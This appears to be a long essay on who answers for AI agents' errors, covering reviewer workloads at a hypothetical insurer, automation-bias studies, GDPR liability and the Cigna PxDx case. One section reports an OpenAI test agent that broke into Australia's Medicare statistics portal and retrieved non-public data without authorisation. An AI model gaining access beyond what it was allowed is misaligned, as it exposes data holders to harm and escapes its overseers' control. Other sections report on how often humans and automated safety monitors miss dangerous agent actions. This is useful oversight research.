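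Green agrees that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he objects that the chief and the suppliers, who put such a system into use, were not held accountable. He also argues that requiring human oversight would weaken leaders' accountability even if the oversight worked. This is harder to accept, because if an insurer's reviewers reliably catch wrong refusals, the insurer has met a large part of its responsibility by hiring them and giving them time.

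He proposes "institutional oversight", under which a public agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions, provide evidence that the planned supervision works, and then win public approval. A private insurer has no electorate to ask, but it could still produce the written justification and the evidence, for instance by planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers stop.

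### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States), an agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it found a way into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

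OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. Agency staff noticed the email the next afternoon. OpenAI reported it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

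Nobody outside OpenAI had set the agent its task or approved its steps, so there was no customer to blame. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and wrote that its models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not authorised to". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, but its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology there on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

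Kwon's explanations for the delay were about how the organisation worked. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he says the company wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, and agrees that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he says staff thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. Dismissing the person who sent the email to a general inbox would not have achieved the changes OpenAI has made. It now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet, and notifies those affected before it has the full facts. Kwon said this had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

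This is an easy case for organisational responsibility, since OpenAI built the agent, ran it and employed everyone involved. A customer's agent that does the same thing is a harder case. Suppose a researcher had asked one of OpenAI's "dots" to look into medical spending and it had broken into the portal. The terms for dots, whose new duties date from two days after the apology, would tend to place responsibility on her rather than OpenAI. Yet her instruction would have been no more dangerous than the one OpenAI's own agent received, and she could not have installed the alarm either.

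The Australian government's response concentrates on companies. A rapid review made 18 recommendations, which the prime minister presented in November. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that one is a new offence of "failure to prevent". It would apply to a company that develops a model which engages in harmful activity, if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, the government accepted the review in full and plans legislation in 2027 with compulsory incident reporting and a new regulator, but has so far promised only to consider reforming the criminal law. "Reasonable steps" is close to the diligence that the AEPD asks of controllers. A company that took such steps would have a defence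 even if its model did harm.

### California's ban on blaming the agent

California has turned part of this reasoning into law. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, which became law on 13 October 2025 after the Assembly approved the final text by 78 votes to none (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, describes it as a simple guardrail and mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

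AB 316 stops defendants in California from arguing that the agent decided by itself, but they can still dispute causation or show that they could not have foreseen the harm. According to a machine-generated summary in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, they can also present evidence that other people or organisations were partly at fault, so they may still be able to argue that the user set the agent up badly. Because the law also covers people who used the AI, a private person whose agent harms a stranger cannot use the agent's autonomy as a defence any more than its supplier can. The law therefore ensures that the defendants are people or organisations, but it does not settle how they should share the loss.

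### Objections

Many organisations buy their agents and cannot see inside the model. The insurer does not know why its agent misread a file, and its supplier may not know either. An agent's steps also vary from run to run, so testing helps less than it does with ordinary software. It seems harsh to hold the insurer responsible for behaviour it could neither explain nor predict.

But the reviewer can see even less than the insurer, which can test the agent on old claims, demand incident reports, control updates or restrict the agent to drafting. An insurer that still cannot tell how often the agent will be wrong has a reason not to let it refuse medical claims. The objection works better as an argument for making suppliers share the responsibility, and it is strongest for a small firm that pays a monthly subscription and cannot demand anything of its supplier. The ICO expects suppliers to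 practise good governance before the sale and to make sure that their systems suit the customer and the task.

Another worry is that people who never answer for anything grow careless, and the accountability experiments in the last section give it some support. But an organisation that answers to outsiders can still hold its own staff accountable for their tasks. The AEPD treats it as an attack when a legitimate user deliberately manipulates an agent into ignoring the organisation's policies, and the argument about missing gauges does not excuse an employee who does this. Organisations can also grow careless if they can blame every failure on an employee, and their decisions affect the most people.

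Minssen and two co-authors argue in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (2026) that agents defy the basic assumptions of data protection law. They write that the distinction between personal and other data breaks down, and that consent and purpose limitation (the rule that an organisation must collect data for specified purposes and keep to them) become "functionally obsolete" when nobody can know in advance what an agent will set out to do.

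Unpredictable agents can make a controller's duties hard to meet. The ICO expects that agents may seek out personal information without anyone's knowledge, or reuse it for new purposes, but it says the controller's duties stay the same. An insurer that cannot say what its agent will do with medical files has a problem with its own plan. Naming a reviewer does not solve it, because the reviewer knows no better what the agent will do. The case against the organisation also does not depend entirely on data protection law. If OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach is right, its agent took no personal data, and the company still had to explain itself to a parliament.

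## Whether a person can check what agents do at scale

The arguments for and against naming a reviewer both depend on how much one person can check in a working day. At the insurer, five reviewers working seven hours each have 2,100 minutes for 3,000 cases, or 42 seconds a case. In that time a reviewer has to open the case, read the letter, compare it with the file and click a button.

Suppose a proper check takes six minutes. That is a modest assumption, because a handler who decides 30 claims a day spends 14 minutes on each, and a reviewer has to read much of the same material. Five reviewers could then check 350 cases a day. The insurer would need about 43 reviewers to check all 3,000.

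### What five reviewers could catch

Assume also that the agent gets 2% of cases wrong, which is 60 a day. The number of these that reviewers stop depends on how many they look at and how likely they are to spot the mistake when they look. They could skim every case, properly check 350 chosen at random, or properly check the 350 riskiest.

The table below uses a catch rate of 13.6% for the skim, taken from an experiment with software testers described later in this section, and an assumed 90% for the six-minute check. It also relies on the assumption that the insurer can rank cases by risk well enough for the top 350 to contain half of the day's errors. All three rates are guesses for claims work.

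| Method | Wrong cases a reviewer looks at | Errors caught | Wrong decisions sent with a reviewer's approval | Wrong decisions sent with nobody's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reviewers skim all 3,000 | 60 | 8 | 52 | 0 |
| Five reviewers check a random 350 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 53 |
| Five reviewers check the riskiest 350 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| 43 reviewers check all 3,000 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 0 |

Skimming and random sampling catch about the same number of errors, and they would catch exactly the same number if a skim caught 10.5% of errors. In the experiment, the testers' catch rate fell to about 5% after 50 prompts. At that rate, the insurer's reviewers would stop three errors a day.

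Checking the riskiest cases catches far more errors, provided the insurer knows which cases those are. If the 350 cases ranked riskiest held only 15% of the errors, the reviewers would again catch about eight. Refusals and large sums are easy to rank as risky, but a routine letter with a stranger's medical file attached is hard to spot unless somebody thought of that mistake beforehand.

Checking a random sample catches the fewest errors, but it lets the insurer measure how often the agent is wrong. Over 20 working days the reviewers would check 7,000 cases, enough to estimate the error rate to within about a third of a percentage point. Reviewers who skim find eight errors a day but cannot tell whether the agent made ten or a hundred.

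Skimming puts a reviewer's name on every decision, which appeals to an organisation that wants its paperwork in order. But it lets through 52 wrong decisions a day, 19 more than the risk-based check, and a reviewer has approved all of them.

The insurer can have the work checked thoroughly if it pays for 43 reviewers. Without the agent it would need 100 handlers, so it would still save 57 salaries. An organisation that says nobody could check so much work has usually chosen both the volume of work and the number of reviewers. But the figure of 43 assumes that reviewers are as attentive to the last case of the day as to the first, and most of the research gives reason to doubt that.

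### Volume and the pressure to keep up

Review easily becomes nominal supervision, which exists on paper but cannot, or does not, change outcomes. The simplest cause is that there is too much to review. The best data on this come from software development, where every proposed change to a program, called a pull request, leaves a record of who reviewed it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company through 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company reached it in the tenth. By then total volume was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

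The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, but roughly doubled the number they approved without commenting.

A reviewer may approve code without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong. But if reviewers had read the extra changes as closely as before, they would probably have found more to comment on. The company had also promised to double its count of merged changes, so a reviewer who slowed down to ask questions made that target harder to reach.

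The effect of the lost review on code quality is less clear. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss slower damage. Automated review also grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, and may have caught the problems that people used to catch. Alternatively, human review may never have caught much. The company was an unusually favourable place to try this, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

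An insurer would be even less likely than an engineer to notice the harm from a bad decision. An engineer who merges a bad change often sees something break. If an insurer refuses a valid claim, the claimant may give up, and the insurer's records will then show a closed case.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern, with complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects belonging to 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that had no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific accounts probably produce most of it. Among accounts that run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was only about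 50% in early 2024, before any AI-written changes were detectable, so agents do not explain all of the shortfall.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open source, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Changes from contributors with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. One would expect the opposite if reviewers focused on the riskiest changes.

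### Cigna's doctors

People were approving decisions in bulk before AI agents existed. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, were using a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) repeats ProPublica's figures that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 30,000 hours if they had spent six minutes on each claim.

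Cigna calls the reporting misleading. It says that PxDx speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments, that the review happens after the patient has had the treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra if Cigna denies the claim. It also says that PxDx does not use AI or an algorithm. A mismatch between treatment and diagnosis may be enough to settle many of these claims, and for those the doctor's signature adds nothing. For the rest, 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to find out that the mismatch isn't enough.

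Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs describe the case as a challenge to doctors denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna argued that its doctors controlled the PxDx algorithm, and that this satisfied the health plan's requirement that a medical director decide what is medically necessary. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading of the plan at the end of March 2025, writing that it would allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

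The ruling is limited as evidence because Drozd was interpreting the words of a health plan and deciding a motion to dismiss, when a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. He did not find that the doctors had worked as ProPublica described. He also accepted a Cigna medical officer's statement that three of the plaintiffs had never had a claim denied through PxDx. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he allowed claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in the interests of a plan's members) to go forward.

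In August 2026 the parties were still gathering evidence, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two named plaintiffs. On 24 August both sides asked the court to approve a timetable in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs would apply by 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class of patients, Cigna would file its opposition in January 2027, and the plaintiffs would reply in March. The filing also mentions a parallel class action over PxDx in Connecticut. The existing order sets the California trial for 30 November 2027.

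### Rare errors and the habit of approving

Even with enough time, a reviewer has to keep expecting to find errors. At a 2% error rate, each of the insurer's reviewers gets 12 wrong cases among her 600 a day. If the supplier improves the agent until only one case in 1,000 is wrong, she gets one wrong case every day or two.

People often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for tools in images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. The insurer would still be better off with the more accurate agent because it makes far fewer mistakes. But the reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of those mistakes, just as managers were becoming more confident in the system.

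Habit also weakens human checking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe.

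Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a single prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

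Anthropic had an interest in this result, which it used to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer about to delete her company's customer database might read more closely. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which would tend to make people more careful. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, about 60% would get through.

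Many users avoid the permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. It also found that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version have written standing permissions, many of which allow almost any command.

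Experience seems to change how people supervise agents. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder is more sceptical of the same data, stressing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

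Both accounts fit the numbers. Experienced users did not interrupt in about 91% of turns, and the data don't show whether they were following the work. Some interruptions were unrelated to safety. About 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 32% because the user wanted to correct it or supply missing technical context. In any case, the insurer's reviewers can't change strategy in this way, because they see the agent's work only after it is finished.

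### Output that looks right

Automation bias affects even people who are neither bored nor rushed. The AEPD lists it as a separate threat from shifting responsibility to the supervisor. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the standard explanation, which comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military. They attribute the bias to how people divide limited attention. Someone with several things to do checks a reliable machine less, and skips more checks as the load grows. On this view, a reviewer with 600 cases who trusts a mostly accurate agent is using her attention fairly sensibly, but the agent's errors still get through.

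In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

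Expertise helped considerably, but even the best readers were wrong more than half the time when the machine was wrong. The experiment probably overstates the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately built trust and then made 30% of the suggestions wrong. It is weak evidence of how often a real product with a lower error rate would mislead people.

A language model also writes fluent explanations. The claims agent's letter refusing a claim will be polite, well organised and specific, whether or not the agent read the doctor's report correctly. Clerks' mistakes often come with other signs of haste, such as a missing date or a half-finished sentence, which help a reviewer decide where to look. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluency strengthens automation bias, but notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly. Explanations do not reliably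 correct the bias. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer medical questions, then showed them a language model's answer with citations, much as a claims agent might. The physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own. In 48 cases the physician had been right and the model was wrong. When no citation seemed to support the model's answer, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23.

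Those numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting citations at random, so harder questions may account for part of the difference. But the result should worry anyone who plans to make review easier by having the agent quote its sources. If the claims agent quotes a real policy clause that doesn't apply to the case, a hurried reviewer may find the letter more convincing than one with no clause.

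### Small steps and missing information

The insurer's agent takes 30,000 actions a day. If the five reviewers split these between them and had to approve every one, each reviewer would have 4.2 seconds per action. More time would only partly help, because some harm shows only when several actions are viewed together. Suppose the agent copies a medical file into a shared folder to look up a date. An hour later, it gives an outside contractor access to the same folder so that he can collect a form. A reviewer could read each step carefully and approve both, and the contractor would have access to the medical file.

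The agent can also change the evidence a reviewer would use. If it first saves the wrong address to the policy record, the letter and the record will match, and neither a careful reviewer nor a software rule that compares the two will find anything wrong.

People supervise complex tasks less than simple ones. Anthropic reports that on its service for developers who build their own agents, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who delegate more. The figures rely on classifications by Anthropic's own model, which had no access to any later review in a customer's own systems.

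Sometimes reviewers cannot see the information they need. One incident in Anthropic's internal log began when a user told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent searched for jobs, chose the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. A prompt asking the user to approve the deletion would have looked like what he had asked for. He needed to see the other jobs with similar names and who owned them. The insurer's reviewers have the same difficulty without the policy file, whether they get 42 seconds or six minutes.

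### When people do catch errors

Review works under some conditions. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% without the model to 82.6% with it. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Each had committed to an answer before seeing the model's, had the sources on the screen, and had only 16 questions to answer.

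Other studies find less automation bias than the mammogram experiment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong one in 29, so following the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure seemed to make the errors caused by wrong advice larger but did not make them more common, which is some evidence that haste is not the only cause of automation bias.

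*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics that looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot. The researchers compared notes by doctors whose patients had used the chatbot before the consultation with notes by doctors whose patients had not. They could not tell the two sets apart, and they conclude that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. These doctors could question the patient in person, whereas the insurer's reviewers have only what the agent and the file give them.

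Programmers, too, sometimes check AI-written code carefully. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on code written by people. He and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for size, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. So people may be reviewing a smaller share of the work while giving some of it more attention. This is roughly how the insurer's risk-based check works, if reviewers are choosing the right changes.

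What the person is asked to approve also matters. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting a task. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or cost rather than danger, but users evidently read the plans. A plan is in ordinary language, it covers the whole task, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent has not started yet.

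Training can help too. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that the aid could be wrong. Those who had seen the aid fail looked up more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis, though still not all they should have. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

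The insurer could copy this cheaply by putting known errors into its reviewers' training. The experiment had only 24 participants and took place in a laboratory, so it does not show how long the effect would last in an office. A reviewer trained to look up four documents before approving a letter also needs time to do it. If her quota stays at 600 cases, she has to choose between following the training and meeting the quota, which is what her manager measures.

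### Automated checks

Many organisations now use software to check agents. In apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* (2026), Lorenzo Cotino, the president of the AEPD, argues that AI will need more human control, but that much of this supervision will have to be automated because it already exceeds what people can do.

Since August 2026, Claude Code on Anthropic's individual and team plans has by default used a second AI model to block actions it classifies as risky and allow the rest. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, this check stopped 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, and did no worse in long sessions than in short ones. It missed 116, of which the human testers caught six. Adding a human reviewer who performed like these testers would therefore have raised the automated check's catch rate by about half a percentage point.

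Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model did the grading.

False alarms seem manageable. In earlier tests on Anthropic's staff, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, the insurer's agent would produce about 120 false alarms a day. Five reviewers could spend six minutes on each and use about a third of their working time. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats under its automated check. People might read prompts more carefully when they are rare, although the studies of rare errors give some reason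 to expect the opposite.

The automated check did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. In 52 cases where Anthropic's agents had overstepped, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the check treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. The user knows best what she agreed to, so this is one question worth asking her in a permission prompt. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

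Claims work would be harder to automate in this way. Deleting a database looks dangerous, but a wrongly refused claim looks like a rightly refused one until someone rereads the medical file. A second model could reread the file, but if it is similar to the agent, it may misread the same sentence. A test on old claims would show how often that happens.

Automated checks also give people more to check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, only 1% of the developers surveyed had never used AI in reviewing code, and 89% check whether the comments that AI posts on the changes they review are valid. The interviews suggest that reviewers turn to AI because they are overloaded, but the results do not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume.

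At the insurer, somebody would have to decide what the automated check blocks, how many false alarms are acceptable and which cases go to a person. The reviewers would see only the cases the check sends them. They could fairly be held responsible for their decisions on those cases, but they would have no chance to stop errors in the others.

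## What data protection law lets an organisation assign

An organisation can ask reviewers to check an agent's work even if they catch few errors, and it may also want them to bear the consequences of the errors they miss. Where personal data are involved, whether it can do so depends largely on the GDPR. Under the regulation, an organisation can assign almost any of its data protection work to an employee or a contractor, but it cannot make an employee liable to data subjects or regulators in its place.

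The UK GDPR contains the same articles with small changes. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has interpreted the EU versions in a series of judgments since 2023, which bind courts in the EU. UK courts may take those judgments into account but do not have to follow them.

### The controller's own duties

Article 5(1) sets out principles for handling personal data, such as keeping the data accurate, using no more than necessary and protecting them against unauthorised disclosure. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following these principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does, which the GDPR calls accountability. The insurer therefore needs records of how it chose the agent, what tests it ran and what it did about the errors it found, because a log of approvals records only that somebody pressed a button 3,000 times a day.

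Article 24 requires the controller to take appropriate technical and organisational measures, and to review and update them. Where proportionate, these include data protection policies, so a staff policy on checking the agent's letters can count. But the controller must also be able to demonstrate that its measures are effective, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023) confirms. If the insurer's reviewers skim every case and stop eight of 60 errors, the insurer would find it hard to show that the policy is effective.

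Article 25 requires data protection by design, both when the controller decides how to process the data and during the processing itself. The insurer makes the most important decisions before the first claim, such as whether the agent needs the whole medical file and whether it can write to an address that is not in the policy record. A reviewer who arrives after those decisions cannot carry out this duty for the insurer.

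Article 32 covers security, including protection against accidental disclosure. Like Article 25, it lets the controller weigh the risk against the cost of protection and the state of the art, so it does not require perfect security. The insurer might justify having five reviewers instead of 43 if cheaper measures had already removed most of the risk. Without those measures, cost counts against the insurer, because the software rule that holds back wrongly addressed letters is so cheap.

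The insurer has to give most of this work to somebody. It can put a security manager in charge of the agent's permissions, a programmer in charge of the address rule and the reviewers in charge of approvals, and hold each of them accountable for doing the job badly. But the legal duties stay with the insurer, because the articles place them on the controller (and, for security, on the processor too), and none of them lets a controller pass its duty to an employee.

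### Instructions to staff

Article 29 is the only part of the GDPR that directly addresses people like the reviewers. It limits staff to the controller's instructions, so a reviewer who copies a claimant's file for a friend breaks the GDPR as well as the staff rules. In the UK she may also commit a crime under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers knowingly or recklessly disclosing personal data without the controller's consent.

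Article 32(4) gives the controller a matching duty to take steps to ensure that people under its authority follow its instructions. An organisation that only writes "check every letter against the file" has not yet taken such steps. The insurer's staffing allows 42 seconds a case, which makes its instruction impossible to follow. No court has had to consider such a quota for an agent's reviewers, but one would be poor evidence that the insurer had met Article 32(4).

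### Sharing duties with another organisation

Organisations can divide data protection work between them, but they cannot choose their legal roles in writing. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-683/21* (2023) shows that formal documents count for little. In March 2020, Lithuania's health minister told the national public health centre to acquire an IT system for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19. The company ITSS built a mobile app for it, and the centre's staff emailed the company about the questions the app should ask. Between April and May, 3,802 people entered information such as their identity numbers, addresses and locations in the app.

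The centre never signed a contract with ITSS or acquired the app, and in June it ended the purchasing process for lack of money. The data protection authority fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000. The centre argued that ITSS was the only controller. ITSS replied that it was a processor following the centre's instructions.

The Court looked at who had actually influenced the purposes and means of the processing. The centre had commissioned the app for its own task and helped decide which questions it contained. It could therefore be a controller even though it had no contract, had handled no data itself and had not authorised the app's release. The app's privacy policy named both organisations as controllers, but this was relevant only if the centre had consented, expressly or implicitly, to being named. The centre would not be responsible for the public app if it had expressly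 objected before the release, which the Court left the Lithuanian court to determine.

The insurer could not change its role with a clause calling the supplier "solely responsible", or with a policy calling each reviewer the "data owner" of her cases, because it had decided to use claims files to settle claims and had chosen an agent to do it.

Two organisations that jointly decide the purposes and means of processing personal data are joint controllers. Article 26 requires them to agree openly which of them does what. They are joint controllers because of those decisions, not because of the agreement, and their shares of responsibility may be unequal. Under Article 26(3), data subjects can exercise their rights against either of them, regardless of the agreement's terms.

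Under Article 28, the controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it needs a contract that binds them to its documented instructions and lets it audit them. If a supplier runs the agent, the insurer can use this contract to require the supplier to test each update, keep logs and report errors. The insurer is still responsible for choosing a suitable supplier and checking on it.

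### Compensation, and the lawyer who kept getting leaflets

Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers damage from an infringement a right to compensation from the controller or processor. A controller involved in the processing is liable for damage caused by unlawful processing. Bird & Bird's *Remedies and liabilities* explains that a processor is liable only if it breaches the GDPR's specific duties for processors, or acts outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Under Article 82(3), either is exempt only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for whatever caused the damage.

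Organisations that blame a reviewer for an agent's mistake need that exemption. The Court of Justice considered a similar defence in *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), which did not involve an AI agent. GP, a self-employed lawyer in Germany, was a client of the legal database company juris. In November 2018 he learned that juris was also using his data for direct marketing. He withdrew his consent in writing and objected to any further use of his data except to send him newsletters. Article 21(3) then required juris to stop using his data for marketing.

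In January 2019 he received two advertising leaflets addressed to him by name. In April he reminded juris of his objection and asked for compensation. Another leaflet came in May, and he had a bailiff deliver his objection. Each leaflet carried a personal code that opened an order form with his details in it on the company's website, and he had a notary record this. He sued for the bailiff's and notary's costs, and for the loss of control over his data.

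juris replied that it had a system for handling objections. Either an employee had not followed instructions, it argued, or acting on the objections in time would have been excessively onerous. The regional court in Saarbrücken asked the Court of Justice whether human error by someone under the controller's authority was enough for the exemption.

The Court began with the burden of proof. Liability under Article 82 depends on fault, but the law presumes that the controller took part in the unlawful processing. The controller therefore has to prove that it is not responsible, and the injured person does not have to prove fault (paragraphs 45 and 46).

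Employees may process data only on the controller's instructions, and Article 32(4) obliges the controller to take steps to ensure that they do. The Court therefore concluded that the controller must make sure its staff apply its instructions correctly, and that it cannot avoid liability "simply by relying on negligence or failure" on their part (paragraphs 47 to 49).

juris had offered a more careful version of its defence. It wanted the exemption to apply when an employee disobeyed instructions and the controller had also met its own duties under Articles 24, 25 and 32. The Court did not adopt this wording. It limited the exemption strictly to cases where the controller can show that the damage is not attributable to it. After a breach by someone under its authority, the controller must prove that there is no causal link between any breach of its own duties under Articles 5, 24 and 32 and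 the damage (paragraphs 50 and 51).

The company's version and the Court's are close, since a controller that has broken none of its duties has no breach that could have caused the damage. But the Court's list includes Article 5, which sets out the data protection principles, including lawfulness. Sending leaflets to someone who has objected is unlawful processing by the company, whoever put him on the mailing list. If a court treats that as the relevant breach, a controller will rarely avoid liability when the employee was doing the company's work. The judgment is not explicit on this point, and controllers can still argue that only organisational failings should count.

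An organisation therefore needs to show more than that it gave instructions and an employee ignored them (paragraph 52). The Court added that accepting such a defence would undermine the right to compensation and the GDPR's aim of protecting people to a high standard (paragraph 53). Most organisations could also use the defence in most cases, since nearly all of them act through employees and give them instructions.

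GP still had to prove that he had suffered damage, because the Court also ruled that breaking the GDPR is not damage in itself. The damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but the award may only compensate for it, so judges may not increase the amount to punish the company or because the company ignored him several times. National law governs the calculation.

### Fines without a named culprit

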